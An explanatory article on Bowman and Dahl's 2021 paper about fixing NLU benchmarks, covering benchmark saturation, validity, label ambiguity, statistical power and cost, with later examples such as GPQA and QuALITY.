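# Bowman and Dahl's "What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?"

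## The paper and the problem it addressed

*What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* is a position paper by Samuel Bowman of New York University and George Dahl of Google Research. It went online in April 2021, and Bowman and Dahl presented it that June at NAACL, the North American conference on computational linguistics. The paper is about the benchmarks researchers use to compare models in natural language understanding (NLU), the branch of language technology concerned with getting machines to interpret text correctly.

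Bowman and Dahl argue that the standard benchmarks had stopped working. Systems with well-known faults scored so high that researchers with better systems had almost no room to show improvement. Some researchers had responded by building tests from examples that current models get wrong, which guarantees low scores for a while. Bowman and Dahl think such scores obscure the abilities researchers want to measure, and that it would be better to repair ordinary benchmarks. They say a benchmark needs validity, reliable annotation, statistical power, and disincentives for socially biased models.

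### Building a benchmark

Bowman had helped to build several of the benchmarks he was now criticising. The first was SNLI, a dataset for natural language inference (NLI) that he and colleagues at Stanford released in 2015. NLI is the task of deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. Bowman later described making the dataset to one of his former doctoral advisers, Christopher Potts (2023), in *Podcast episode*. He wanted to know whether neural networks could learn to reason about meaning, and networks at the time had to learn everything from their training examples. The best existing dataset, written by experts, had about a hundred examples. Another had about 5,000 for training. Its creators ran a competition meant for neural networks, but as Bowman remembers it, none of the top ten or so entries used one.

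So he turned to crowdsourcing, hiring many non-experts over the internet for small paid jobs. Each worker read a sentence and wrote three more: one that the first entailed, one that contradicted it, and one that did neither. So that workers wouldn't need training in semantics, the instructions told them to think of photographs and to treat two sentences as contradictory if they could not plausibly caption the same photo. The workers never saw any photos. After eight to ten weeks of this, plus a round in which workers relabelled data to check it, he had about 500,000 sentence pairs.

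Researchers then divide such a collection into three parts. Developers train a model on the training set, tune it on the validation set, and publish its score on the test set. All three parts come from one source, so the test examples statistically resemble the training examples. Testing a model this way is called IID evaluation, where IID stands for "independent and identically distributed".

The weakness of the arrangement showed early. Almost all of SNLI's sentences described everyday photo scenes, such as people playing with dogs in a park, and Bowman suspected that models scored well by memorising which words about dogs and Frisbees go together. For the follow-up, MultiNLI, he and colleagues led by Adina Williams took sentences from ten sources, including news articles and telephone calls, and put only five into the training data. To Bowman's surprise, models did about as well on the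 other five. He told Potts that he still did not really know why, but guessed that whatever shortcuts the dataset allowed worked across all ten sources.

Bowman and Dahl describe the problem by distinguishing tasks from benchmarks. A *task* is a language skill that a model should show in a given input and output format. A *benchmark* is a concrete dataset and metric, in one text domain, meant to measure performance on the task. For example, multiple-choice reading comprehension is a task, and the Cosmos benchmark is meant to measure it by a model's accuracy on one sample of passages and questions taken from English personal narratives. Researchers want to know how well a model performs the task, but they can only run the benchmark, and Bowman and Dahl concede that nobody has a general way to prove that a benchmark faithfully measures its task.

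### Scores near the ceiling

Most of the paper's evidence of problems with benchmarking comes from two collections of benchmarks on which Bowman also worked. In *GLUE*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) gathered nine existing English datasets covering grammar, sentiment, paraphrase and inference, with training sets of 634 to 393,000 examples. Researchers uploaded a model's answers to a website and received a score for each task and an average over all nine. The average became widely used, and according to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), which criticizes the practice, researchers came to treat GLUE and its successor as "a general marker of progress" for the whole field.

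The top average score on GLUE rose from 70.0 at launch to 83.9 by late May 2019. To find out how much room for improvement remained, Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, hired crowdworkers, gave them 20 practice examples per task, and had five of them label each item in a sample of up to 500 test examples. The workers' majority vote scored 87.1, and by early July the best model had scored 88.4. According to Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020), researchers needed about 18 years to reach human performance on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, about six to pass it on the photo collection ImageNet, and about one on GLUE.

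The human figure may be too low, and Nangia and Bowman themselves call it conservative. On a task built from pairs of questions on the website Quora, models trained on 364,000 examples beat the workers by more than 12 points on one of the two metrics, but the researchers had trouble writing instructions that matched the dataset's labels. On the items where all five workers agreed, people averaged 93.7 and BERT 83.5, a wider gap than on the full sample. So some of the apparent parity came from people guessing at labelling conventions that the models had learned from data.

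GLUE's organisers had by then started on a harder successor, *SuperGLUE*. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) asked researchers for task proposals, received about 30, and settled on eight tasks, two of them from GLUE. Their strongest BERT model averaged 71.5, against 89.8 for people, and they believed the gaps would be "challenging to close". Less than two years later, Bowman and Dahl described all eight tasks as effectively saturated.

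According to the 2021 paper, the organisers had to exclude the large majority of proposed tasks because BERT already did as well as, or better than, a majority vote of crowdworkers. The 2019 account of SuperGLUE gives other reasons too. Some proposals had licensing problems or formats too complicated for a general benchmark, and some tasks proved hard to teach to crowdworkers. BERT did beat the workers on PAWS, a paraphrase dataset, by 91.9% to 84%. But people led by 94.9 to 91.0 on GAP, which tests whether a reader can tell whom a pronoun refers to, and by 88.4% to 82.3% on judging whether a search query is well formed. The organisers dropped those two because the lead was too small to be useful. It would have been more accurate to say that BERT left too little room for improvement than that it matched people, but the practical problem was much the same, since a public call to the whole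 field had turned up few tasks that were clearly hard for a 2018 model.

These benchmarks had reached *saturation*, meaning that top scores were so high that further improvement could hardly be measured. Bowman and Dahl infer this mostly from the human scores. They see no reason to expect much more headroom once systems pass serious estimates of human performance. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because models can still differ measurably after all of them have passed the human baseline, as Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) point out in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They define saturation without a human baseline, calling a benchmark saturated when the best models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score anyone has observed.

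Human baselines are also less reliable than they look on a leaderboard. SuperGLUE's human score on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, is 89.0, but it comes from 100 test questions, so its 95% margin of error is about six points either way. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) concludes that such baselines are not reliable enough to support claims of superhuman performance. Passing the human score was therefore a warning sign of saturation, not proof of it. Still, the problem Bowman and Dahl saw in GLUE and SuperGLUE persists under the stricter definition of saturation. Akhtar and colleagues found that nearly half of 60 language-model benchmarks were saturated, with older ones saturated more often.

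### Failures on simple sentences

If the models had really mastered these tasks, saturation would be good news, and researchers could move on. Bowman and Dahl therefore also need evidence that the high-scoring systems still lacked the skills being tested.

Bowman and Dahl cite *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), in which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen suspected that inference models had learned to answer "entailment" whenever every word of the second sentence appears in the first. This rule gives the right answer when "The judge was paid by the actor" is followed by "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong one when it is followed by "The judge paid the actor". Among the MultiNLI training examples to which the rule applied, McCoy and colleagues found that it gave the right label in 2,158 cases and the wrong one in 261, so a model that adopted it would rarely be corrected in training.

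They then built a test set called HANS, in which the rule and two narrower versions of it each give the right answer half the time. All four models they trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, had scored well on MultiNLI's own test set. On the HANS examples where the rule gives the wrong answer, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, compared with 50% for random guessing. BERT did somewhat better than the others on some kinds of sentence pair. It got 39% on pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor". But it got 0% when the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

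The sentences in HANS come from templates, and sentences like them are uncommon, so the 0% does not estimate how often BERT would misread ordinary text. McCoy and colleagues also used the smaller of the two standard versions of BERT. But the result shows that a model could do well on MultiNLI while largely ignoring who did what to whom, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that MultiNLI measures inference. It may also explain Bowman's surprise about the ten sources. McCoy and colleagues conjecture that counterexamples to the rule are scarce in inference data that crowdworkers write in this way, whatever the genre. If so, testing on new genres would not have revealed that models relied on the rule.

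Bowman and Dahl also rely on a second, broader study, *Beyond Accuracy* (2020). In it, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues borrowed an idea from software testing and made a grid of basic linguistic abilities, with a tool for generating many small tests of each. They used this method to find critical failures in commercial and leading research models on three tasks. A team responsible for a commercial sentiment-analysis product also used it and found new bugs, even though they had already tested the product extensively.

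Models that later topped leaderboards had similar trouble. SuperGLUE includes a diagnostic set of inference problems, and in a 2020 talk, *How do we fix natural language understanding evaluation?*, Bowman reported a ten-point gap on it between people and T5, then one of the strongest models. One of his examples was that "I ate pizza with some friends" does not entail "I ate some friends". He also doubted that anyone could build another GLUE-style benchmark soon, and wondered whether researchers' ability to build models was improving faster than their ability to build hard tests.

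### The rival cure, and the limits of the paper

Others had drawn a more radical conclusion from the same facts. In September 2020 Facebook's AI researchers launched Dynabench, a platform whose developers had four complaints about fixed test sets: they saturate, they contain artifacts (accidental patterns that let a model find the right label without the intended skill), researchers overfit to them, and their scores can be misleading. In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) proposed having people write examples that fool a current model, having other people check them, and starting a new round whenever the models catch up. Bowman and Dahl accept that these concerns are justified but reject the proposal, at least as a way of making benchmarks. They hold that researchers can address the concerns within static, IID evaluation.

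Bowman and Dahl describe their goal as "primarily scientific". They want machines that show a comprehensive and reliable understanding of everyday text, for some well-defined task, language variety and topic. They therefore set aside how much computing power and data a model needs, although both matter in many applications. They also set aside few-shot learning, in which a model sees only a small part of the available training examples. They grant that success with so few examples is clear evidence of success more generally, but they are interested in people who want excellent performance on a task and will pay to collect the data for it. For those people, the limit on training examples is artificial.

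### Benchmarks without training sets

This last exclusion has aged worst. When Potts asked Bowman in 2023 what the field had learned about making datasets, one of Bowman's biggest points was that benchmarks need training sets less and less. SNLI had needed half a million examples to give researchers any idea whether a neural network could do inference at all. By 2023 researchers were concentrating on single general-purpose models, which learn from huge amounts of text before being tested on any benchmark. Most of the tasks in BIG-bench, a large collection that Bowman called a kind of spiritual descendant of SNLI, had no training examples.

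The 2021 paper assumes that anyone who wants a good score on a task will train a model on labelled examples of it. Yet the one lesson about benchmark design that Bowman said he would confidently pass on was to avoid building in assumptions about what kind of system will solve the benchmark. He and his colleagues had set up SNLI's leaderboard for models that compress each sentence into a single list of numbers, and the best models turned out not to do that. They nearly made a similar mistake with GLUE, and decided only at the last minute to accept any method that could produce a score.

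Much of the argument holds whether or not a benchmark includes a training set, because all four criteria apply mainly to the test examples. A test set can be invalid, mislabelled, too small or unable to reveal social bias in either case. Benchmark makers who now don't have to pay for hundreds of thousands of training examples can spend the money on better test examples. Bowman moved in this direction himself, from anonymous crowdworkers to freelancers he got to know individually, and then, for one dataset, to PhD students in the later years of their degrees, who did nearly all of the annotation.

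## Validity and reliable labels

Bowman and Dahl call a benchmark valid if a significantly higher score on it is strong evidence that the higher-scoring system is better at the task. They list three minimum requirements. The test examples must reflect the full range of words and constructions that people use in the chosen domain and language variety. There must be a plausible way for the examples to test every language skill the task requires. And they must be free enough of annotation artifacts that no system can get near human scores without those skills.

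Bowman and Dahl know of no simple test for validity. But if a benchmark is valid, they say, a clear improvement on it should carry over to any other "valid and reasonable" test of the same task in the same domain. Researchers can check this by building a second test set and seeing whether the results hold. It can't serve as a definition of validity, though, because it relies on the word "valid".

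Freiesleben and Zezulka, two philosophers of science, have since made the idea more precise. Their paper *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) borrows from psychological testing the view that validity belongs to the conclusion drawn from a score, rather than to the benchmark. A researcher should state the conclusion, list the conditions under which it would follow, look for evidence for and against each condition, and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. Concluding that a model will do equally well on new examples from the same source requires only standard statistical assumptions. Concluding that it will do well on other benchmarks requires evidence from those benchmarks. Concluding that it is good at the task itself also requires arguing that the examples represent the task and that the metric tracks success at it.

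Their main example is ImageNet, a collection of photos. When researchers rebuilt its test set using the original procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. So ImageNet is decent evidence about which of two models classifies images better, but poor evidence about how often either will be wrong.

In the 2021 paper, Bowman and Dahl state the validity criterion in two ways. They define it in terms of comparing systems, but in their summary of the criteria they say that good performance on the benchmark should imply robust performance on the task. A benchmark can meet the first standard and fail the second. McCoy and colleagues found that BERT scored 0% on some simple sentence pairs. This shows that a high MultiNLI score did not imply robust inference, but not that MultiNLI ranked models in the wrong order.

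Many benchmark makers offer no argument for validity. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, started from 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They narrowed these down with keywords and a language model, and 29 expert reviewers then selected and assessed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. Of these papers, 78.2% defined what they meant to measure, but 47.8% of the definitions concerned something with no agreed meaning, such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. In 12.3% of cases the makers took all their items from easily available datasets, and only 17.1% used any random sampling. Scores on items from convenient sources can be misleading. For instance, the AIME mathematics exam bans calculators, so its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with, and a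 model's score on it would not predict how the model handles larger numbers.

Only 53.4% of the papers presented evidence that their benchmark was valid, and even a suggestion that the design better captured what users want could count as evidence. About a third compared the benchmark with similar ones, and a similar share compared it with human performance. These figures describe what papers reported, not how valid the benchmarks were, and two reviewers coding the same paper agreed only moderately. Bean and colleagues also examine GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as an example. They judge it generally valid for school mathematics, but want more clarity when people treat its scores as evidence of logical reasoning. This illustrates Freiesleben and Zezulka's point about conclusions.

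### Where test examples come from

Many tasks have nothing suitable to sample, although sampling is the obvious way to cover the language people use. Inference and reading comprehension need pairs of related texts, which people rarely produce naturally. The Natural Questions dataset consists of real questions, but Bowman and Dahl point out that people put questions to a particular product and ask what they think it can answer. Tasks that need only one text, such as filling in a missing word, can use any text, but success depends heavily on factual knowledge. For example, completing "The capital of Australia is ___" mostly tests knowledge of geography.

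Experts can write examples that isolate a skill, and small expert-written datasets have introduced several important tasks, including the Winograd Schema Challenge, which has 273 examples. Cost is one objection to building large benchmarks this way, but Bowman and Dahl worry more about the experts' control over what is tested. The experts belong to the same community as the people whose systems are being tested, and they are likely to write about phenomena that community already studies. That works for diagnosing a known weakness, as HANS does, but it is a bad way to set priorities for a whole field because experts won't write tests for problems they haven't noticed. Some researchers have tried to get around this by borrowing lists of required skills from outside the field, but Bowman and Dahl doubt that thorough enough lists exist for most tasks.

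Crowdworkers are cheaper than experts and don't favour particular linguistic phenomena. Under standard practice, however, they write repetitive, easy examples that often fail to isolate the skill being tested. For example, someone who has to write many contradictions will soon discover that they can just add "not" to a sentence.

Bowman and Dahl therefore want to combine expert and crowdsourced work. Experts can repair a finished crowdsourced test set, for instance by editing examples slightly so that the correct label changes, or they can intervene while the crowdworkers are still writing.

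### Trials of expert help

Bowman and Dahl's example of intervention is *OCNLI*, a Chinese inference dataset of about 56,000 sentence pairs. Hu, Richardson and colleagues (2020) hired 145 language students to write sentences under four sets of instructions. The first and plainest followed MultiNLI and asked for one sentence per label. The second asked for three per label, on the theory that the third sentence would take more thought. The third added a bonus for varied sentences and for contradictions without words like "not". The fourth and strictest allowed such a word in only one contradiction out of three. A model trained on a translation of MultiNLI scored 78.9%, 77.3%, 71.3% and 70.8% on the four versions, in that order. Annotators agreed with the gold label almost as often on the strict versions as on the plain one, so bad labels probably don't explain much of the added difficulty.

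The artifacts remained, however. Hu and colleagues took their test examples only from the two versions that discouraged "not", and a model that saw just the second sentence of each pair still got about 65% right. The figure for MultiNLI was 62%, and always choosing the most common label would have scored 38%. Students who were kept from relying on "not" often wrote "only" instead, which became a new clue to the label. Bowman and Dahl cite OCNLI as evidence that small interventions can significantly improve data quality. That seems generous, because although the examples got harder, the label could be guessed from the second sentence alone about as well as in MultiNLI. The writers were also university students of language rather than ordinary crowdworkers.

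In *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?*, Parrish, Huang and colleagues (2021) ran a controlled comparison in which 121 crowdworkers, divided into three groups, wrote inference examples over five weekly rounds. The first group had no expert help. For the second, linguists studied each week's examples, banned the words that most gave away each label, and paid 5 to 10 cents extra for optional challenges, such as writing a sentence that shares no content words with the original. The third group had all of this plus a chatroom with the linguists.

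By the fifth round, a model trained on MultiNLI scored 87% on the unaided group's examples, 82% with linguists involved, and 84% with linguists and chat. Artifacts also grew more slowly in the two guided groups, although the difference barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). Models trained on the guided examples did no better on other inference datasets. This matters less for a test set than for a training set, but it suggests that the linguists fixed little beyond the particular flaws they looked for. With the linguists' time counted at $40 an hour, an example cost about 38 cents without them, 50 cents with them, and 60 cents with the chatroom, which had no measurable benefit.

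Training the writers produced the largest gains. In *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned crowdworkers to one of four ways of writing multiple-choice questions about a passage. One group only wrote questions, and a second also explained their answers. The other two groups completed a tutorial and three practice rounds. After each round, workers received feedback and only the better ones continued. Experts graded the work in one of these groups, and the best workers took over most of the grading in the other.

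Nangia and colleagues then compared people and models on the questions whose answer all annotators agreed on:

| Protocol | RoBERTa's gap to people (points) | UnifiedQA's gap to people (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions only | 7.0 | 2.9 |
| Questions with explanations | 5.5 | 2.9 |
| Training, graded mostly by other workers | 9.7 | 1.4 |
| Training, graded by experts | 13.9 | 6.7 |

Expert grading roughly doubled the room for improvement for both models. It also seems to have reduced artifacts, since a model that saw the passage and answer options but not the question scored 52.0% on the expert-graded set and 69.9% on the plain one. Grading by other workers was much less reliable, probably because they agreed with each other far less than the experts did. The explanations were not worth the effort, since nearly half of a sample of 100 were duplicates or near-duplicates, and most of those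 were trivial, such as "Good and deep knowledge is needed to answer this question".

Expert grading raised the cost per question from $1.75 to $3.76, but nearly all of the increase was the cost of training, which would be spread over more questions in a larger dataset. It is unclear from the trial whether the method worked because the feedback was good or because it kept the best writers, since only 20% of the workers who finished the tutorial reached the final round. Bowman, who worked on both of the 2021 trials, concluded in his slides for a talk on his paper with Dahl that neither peer feedback nor agreement among annotators can replace expert time.

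The expert-graded set showed no gain, however, across all the questions that ten people had labelled, including the disputed ones. UnifiedQA trailed people by 3.0 points on that set and 3.3 on the plain set. Both the model and people did worse on the harder questions, so measuring the benefit of such questions depends on knowing which labels to trust.

### Wrong labels and honest disagreement

Bowman and Dahl describe three ways a label can fail. An annotator can be careless, the instructions can leave the right answer undefined, or careful annotators can reasonably disagree about what a text means. Having several people label each example catches most carelessness, and pilot studies can fix most bad instructions. Reasonable disagreement is harder to deal with. Bowman and Dahl's example is whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". Most speakers of American English would probably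 say no, but many pedants and regulatory officials have argued that it does.

Random labelling mistakes lower the scores of people and models about equally, but disagreement among annotators gives models an advantage. A person answers the burrito question with their own view, while a model trained on thousands of labelled examples can learn how the typical annotator answers.

Suppose that 20% of a benchmark's items are ambiguous, people split 60/40 on each of them, and the gold label is always the more popular answer. A person who gets every clear item right and reports their own view on the rest will score 80% + (20% × 0.6) = 92% on average. A model that always predicts the popular answer will score 100% and appear superhuman, even though it understands the text no better than the person does.

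The effect is smaller in real benchmarks, because they estimate the popular answer from a handful of votes. With a 60/40 split, a vote of five people picks the more popular answer only about 68% of the time. If the gold labels come from such votes, the model's expected score falls to about 93.7%. If the human baseline is also a vote of five, as it was for GLUE, people score about 91.3%. The model's unearned lead is then a little over 2 points instead of 8. That is still more than the best model's 1.3-point lead over people on GLUE in July 2019, although GLUE mixes nine tasks, which may not all be this ambiguous.

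Bowman and Dahl support the 20% figure with a study by Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski, who found significant ambiguity in 20% of examples across several entailment datasets. They also report that 36% of the short-answer annotations in Natural Questions differ significantly from the majority answer. The two percentages aren't comparable, because the second counts individual annotations rather than questions, and some of the disagreement may be error. Image datasets have the same problem. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite an estimate that about 20% of ImageNet's pictures have several plausible labels, and report that the performance gaps between models shrank when experts marked every label that applied.

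Bowman and Dahl offer two remedies. The simpler one is to find and discard ambiguous examples. This takes little work, but it can reduce validity, because ambiguity is part of ordinary language and a benchmark without it no longer covers the language's full range. It can also remove the most useful examples. Keeping only unanimous items in Nangia and colleagues' trial would leave 71% of the plain questions and 58% of the expert-graded ones. Multiple-choice questions partly avoid this problem, because if one option is debatable and the others are clearly wrong, any competent reader should choose the debatable one.

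The alternative is to keep ambiguous examples and stop insisting on a single answer. A benchmark can accept any answer that trustworthy annotators support, or require the model to predict what share of them chose each label. But estimating those shares takes many annotators. If ten people label an item on which opinion splits 60/40, the standard error of the estimate is about 15 percentage points, so ten votes aren't enough to reliably distinguish that item from one with a 50/50 split. A hundred votes reduce the error to about 5 points but cost ten times as much.

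### Using people to find hard questions

Bowman later helped build two datasets that use human performance to find questions that are difficult but have clear answers. For the first, *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) hired 22 freelance writers, most with degrees or experience in literature or teaching, to write multiple-choice questions about articles averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Five people then had 45 seconds per question to search the article and answer, while three or five others answered after reading the whole article without a time limit. If most of the hurried readers got a question wrong and the careful readers got it right, the question counted as hard and its writer earned a bonus.

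Pang and colleagues cite Bowman and Dahl's paper as one reason for testing questions on hurried people instead of on a model. Selecting questions that a particular model gets wrong might have made the dataset less useful for testing other models. Careful readers also answered the questions, which helps guard against bad labels. A question with a wrong answer key would seem hard if only hurried readers were tested, but the careful readers' answers should expose the error. About half of the 6,737 questions qualified as hard. People scored 89.1% on those, and the best model scored 46.7%. The method was slow and expensive, at $9.10 per question.

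The time limit was a weaker test of whether a question requires understanding the whole article. Annotators judged that 26.1% of hard questions and 21.7% of easy ones needed at least a third of the text, a small difference. *L-Eval* (2023), a later benchmark that reused 202 of the questions, reports that models could solve most QuALITY questions by extracting the right paragraphs, and its creators had to correct or delete some questions with annotation errors. The 45-second limit also suited the models of 2021, most of which could process only a few hundred words at a time. There is no reason to expect the same questions to be hard for a model that can process the whole article at once.

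GPQA applies a similar idea to graduate-level science. Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 multiple-choice questions. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), other experts in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% excluding mistakes they recognised in hindsight. Skilled people from outside the field got 34%, despite having full access to the web and spending over 30 minutes per question on average. Most researchers use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most of the outsiders got wrong.

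GPQA is very different from the tasks discussed in the 2021 paper, which require no expertise beyond fluency in the language. It mostly tests scientific knowledge and reasoning, which Bowman and Dahl had wanted to keep separate from language understanding. It is also evidence of how hard it had become to find tasks that ordinary readers could do and models could not.

GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA's Diamond questions when the benchmark came out. By September 2026, the best score in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* results was 95.45%, and the company had stopped running the test on new models because it was saturated. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%. The page's comparison with the experts' 65% is misleading, because the experts' score comes from the full set of 448 questions, and a question only got into Diamond if both experts had answered it correctly.

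A score of 96.3% on 198 questions means about seven wrong answers. Without rechecking those seven questions, nobody can tell whether they are the hardest in the set or the ones with mistakes in the answer key.

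## Enough test examples, and tests for social bias

Even with a perfect answer key, 198 questions are too few to detect a small real difference between two models. Bowman and Dahl's third criterion is that a benchmark should have enough *statistical power*, the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. Researchers conventionally want power of at least 80%.

The number of examples needed depends on how hard they are. An example that both models answer correctly doesn't help show which is better. A hard, reliably labelled test can therefore be moderate in size, while a test full of easy examples has to be much larger.

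Bowman and Dahl think a few thousand test examples are enough, under typical conditions, to detect an improvement from 80% to 81% accuracy. Detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1% takes "two orders of magnitude more evaluation data", or about a hundred times as much, even though both improvements eliminate 5% of a model's errors. This worries them because models improve quickly, so much of a good benchmark's future value lies in comparing models that are already highly accurate.

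### Checking the hundredfold claim

They cite *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020), a study of statistical power in language research, for both figures. McNemar's test is the standard way to compare two models on the same examples. It uses only the examples that exactly one model gets right, and checks whether they favour one model by more than chance would explain.

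Let *d* be the share of examples on which exactly one model is right, and δ the gap in accuracy. On *n* examples, we expect *nd* disagreements, and the better model should win *n*δ more of them than it loses. The test squares that margin and divides it by the number of disagreements, which gives *n*δ²/*d*. A result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. If the expected result were exactly 3.84, bad luck would push it below the threshold about half the time, so 80% power requires an expected result of about 7.84. Rearranging gives

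*n* ≈ 7.84 *d*/δ².

If the models at 80% and 81% disagree on 5% of examples, the test set needs about 3,900 examples to tell them apart, which fits Bowman and Dahl's "few thousand". The models would disagree on about 196 of those examples, and the better one would be right on roughly 118 of them.

Models that score 98% and 98.1% get only 2% and 1.9% of the examples wrong, so they disagree on at most 3.9%, and *d* can't stay at 5%. If disagreements become rarer in proportion to errors, *d* falls to 0.5% and detecting the gap takes about 39,000 examples, ten times as many as before. The claim probably assumes that *d* stays the same, in which case a gap one tenth the size would require a hundred times as many examples.

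Card and colleagues provide a way to estimate *d* from real models. They obtained the test predictions of ten strong models on GLUE and fitted an equation that predicts how often two models agree, given the weaker model's accuracy and the gap between them. It predicts 12.5% disagreement in the first case and 1.6% in the second. Here are the results under three assumptions:

| Assumption about disagreement | Examples for 80% → 81% | Examples for 98% → 98.1% | Increase |
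|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, falling to 0.5% | 3,900 | 39,000 | 10 times |
| Predicted by Card and colleagues' equation | 9,800 | 125,000 | 13 times |
| The models never make the same error | 31,000 | 306,000 | 10 times |

The middle row is the most realistic, but its figure of 125,000 is rough, because a small error in the fitted equation changes the result a lot when models disagree so rarely. But the method matches Card and colleagues' own results. They estimate that SST-2, a sentiment test in GLUE with 1,821 test examples, could reliably detect a gap of 1.02 points, and the formula gives about 1,880 examples for that gap.

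So the increase is closer to tenfold than a hundredfold. Combining the first row's 3,900 with the third row's 306,000 gives about 78-fold, but that assumes, without good reason, that weaker models mostly share their errors while stronger ones share none. Even with this correction, existing benchmarks are generally too small. Of the nine test sets for which Card and colleagues estimate the smallest detectable gap, eight have fewer than 10,000 examples. The exception, the Quora question pairs, has about 391,000, enough to detect a gap of 0.11 points.

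Researchers were already claiming improvements that their test sets were too small to confirm. On MRPC, a paraphrase test with 1,725 examples, the average claimed improvement was 0.63 points, but the smallest improvement the test could reliably detect was 1.62. Most of the papers claiming such improvements reported no significance test. Card and colleagues estimate that only 46% of the comparisons had adequate statistical power.

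Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. Suppose a new model is really 2 points better than an old one, the two models disagree on 10% of examples, and the test set has 500 examples. Card and colleagues calculate that a significance test has only about a 25% chance of detecting the improvement. When it does, the measured gap will be almost twice the true one on average, because only samples that overstate the gap can reach significance.

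### What a larger test costs

Bowman and Dahl estimate that a dataset of 500,000 inference examples, each labelled by ten people, would cost over $1 million. They assume that writing an example takes one minute, labelling one takes 45 seconds, workers earn $15 an hour, and the makers discard 10% of the examples because annotators disagree. They leave out the crowdsourcing platform's fees.

The arithmetic in the cost estimate is correct. To end up with 500,000 examples, workers have to write about 556,000. Each takes 60 seconds to write and 450 seconds to label ten times, so the job takes about 78,700 hours and costs $1.18 million. Labelling accounts for 88% of that. The ten labels serve the second criterion rather than the third, so spending on reliability leaves less money for size.

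The 125,000 examples in the table's middle row would cost about $295,000 at the same rate of $2.36 per finished example. But Bowman and Dahl call their assumptions about speed very optimistic. Pang and colleagues paid $9.10 per question for careful work on QuALITY, and at that rate 125,000 questions would cost about $1.14 million.

Bowman and Dahl consider a million dollars affordable for a well-funded field. They point out that public estimates of the cost of GPT-3 exceed $10 million, and argue that researchers waste time and computing power when they can't measure progress. They also warn that investments this large will be rare, and are likely to go to the few languages and tasks that already get most of the attention. Turning annotation into a game could provide free labour, but experts would have to spend time making the game enjoyable, and the format would limit what data they could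 collect.

A year later, Bowman seemed less concerned about the size of test sets. In his 2022 keynote, *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, he recommended building hard test sets slowly and carefully, and added, "It's okay if they're smaller!" He reasoned that benchmarks no longer needed large training sets, and that developers no longer had to tune their models' settings as much, which made small test sets safer to use.

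This is consistent with the 2021 paper, which allowed moderate sizes if the examples were hard. But neither reason reduces the role of chance in selecting the test examples. If two models disagree on 20% of a 500-question test, the smallest gap it can reliably detect is about 5.6 points. That may be enough to compare one generation of models with the next, but not to rank models with similar scores.

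### A small test near its ceiling

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example of both problems, small size and high scores. Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 questions that people find easy, some with images. One asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. They built the test from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries, in May or June 2026. By November, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try.

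A test of 544 questions is probably too small to reliably distinguish 96% accuracy from 98%, a gap of about 11 questions. By the formula above, it is large enough only if the two models disagree on at most 2.8% of the questions, or about 15, with the better model right on about 13 of those. Card and colleagues' equation predicts 3.7% disagreement, which would require about 715 questions. At that rate, 544 questions give roughly a two-in-three chance of detecting the gap. If the models had no errors in common, the test would need nearly 1,200 questions.

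These figures assume independent questions and one answer per question. The questions come in 136 families of four closely related variants, so they contain less information than 544 unrelated ones. Running each model several times offsets this a little by averaging out random variation in its answers. A two-point difference is about the smallest the test can detect, and the five best single-try scores span two points.

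Kelly and colleagues also scored the models on whether they were consistently right across repeated runs and the variants in a family. The five best averaged 85.8%. Part of the large drop is arithmetic, since a model with an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right will get four in a row right only 89% of the time. But the stricter score in effect made the test harder without adding questions, and it separates the models much better, with a range of 80.5% to 92.4%. If each family counts as one item, detecting a gap of that size would take about 150 families even if the two models failed on entirely different ones. If their failures overlapped slightly, the existing 136 would be enough.

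They also report confidence intervals for the difference between each model's best-case and consistent performance. This is still unusual, as only 16.0% of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### How a benchmark can reward bias

Bowman and Dahl's first three criteria are about measuring language understanding, but they add the fourth, on social bias, for ethical reasons. They acknowledge that a system can understand language well and still be prejudiced, and remark that typical human behaviour shows this even better than any model. But researchers and engineers share trained models widely, so a model built to do well on a benchmark can soon end up in a product. Bowman and Dahl therefore want benchmarks to favour a model without harmful social biases over an otherwise equivalent model that has them.

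Ordinary test data can reward social bias. Suppose 5% of a test's examples ask whom a pronoun refers to, and the only clue is a stereotype about men's and women's jobs. If the stereotype gives the right answer in 80% of these examples, a model that relies on it will score 80% on them, while a model that ignores it and guesses between two people will score 50%. This gives the biased model a 1.5-point advantage on the whole test, which is more than the average improvement of about one point that Card and colleagues found in papers claiming a new best result on the main MultiNLI test set.

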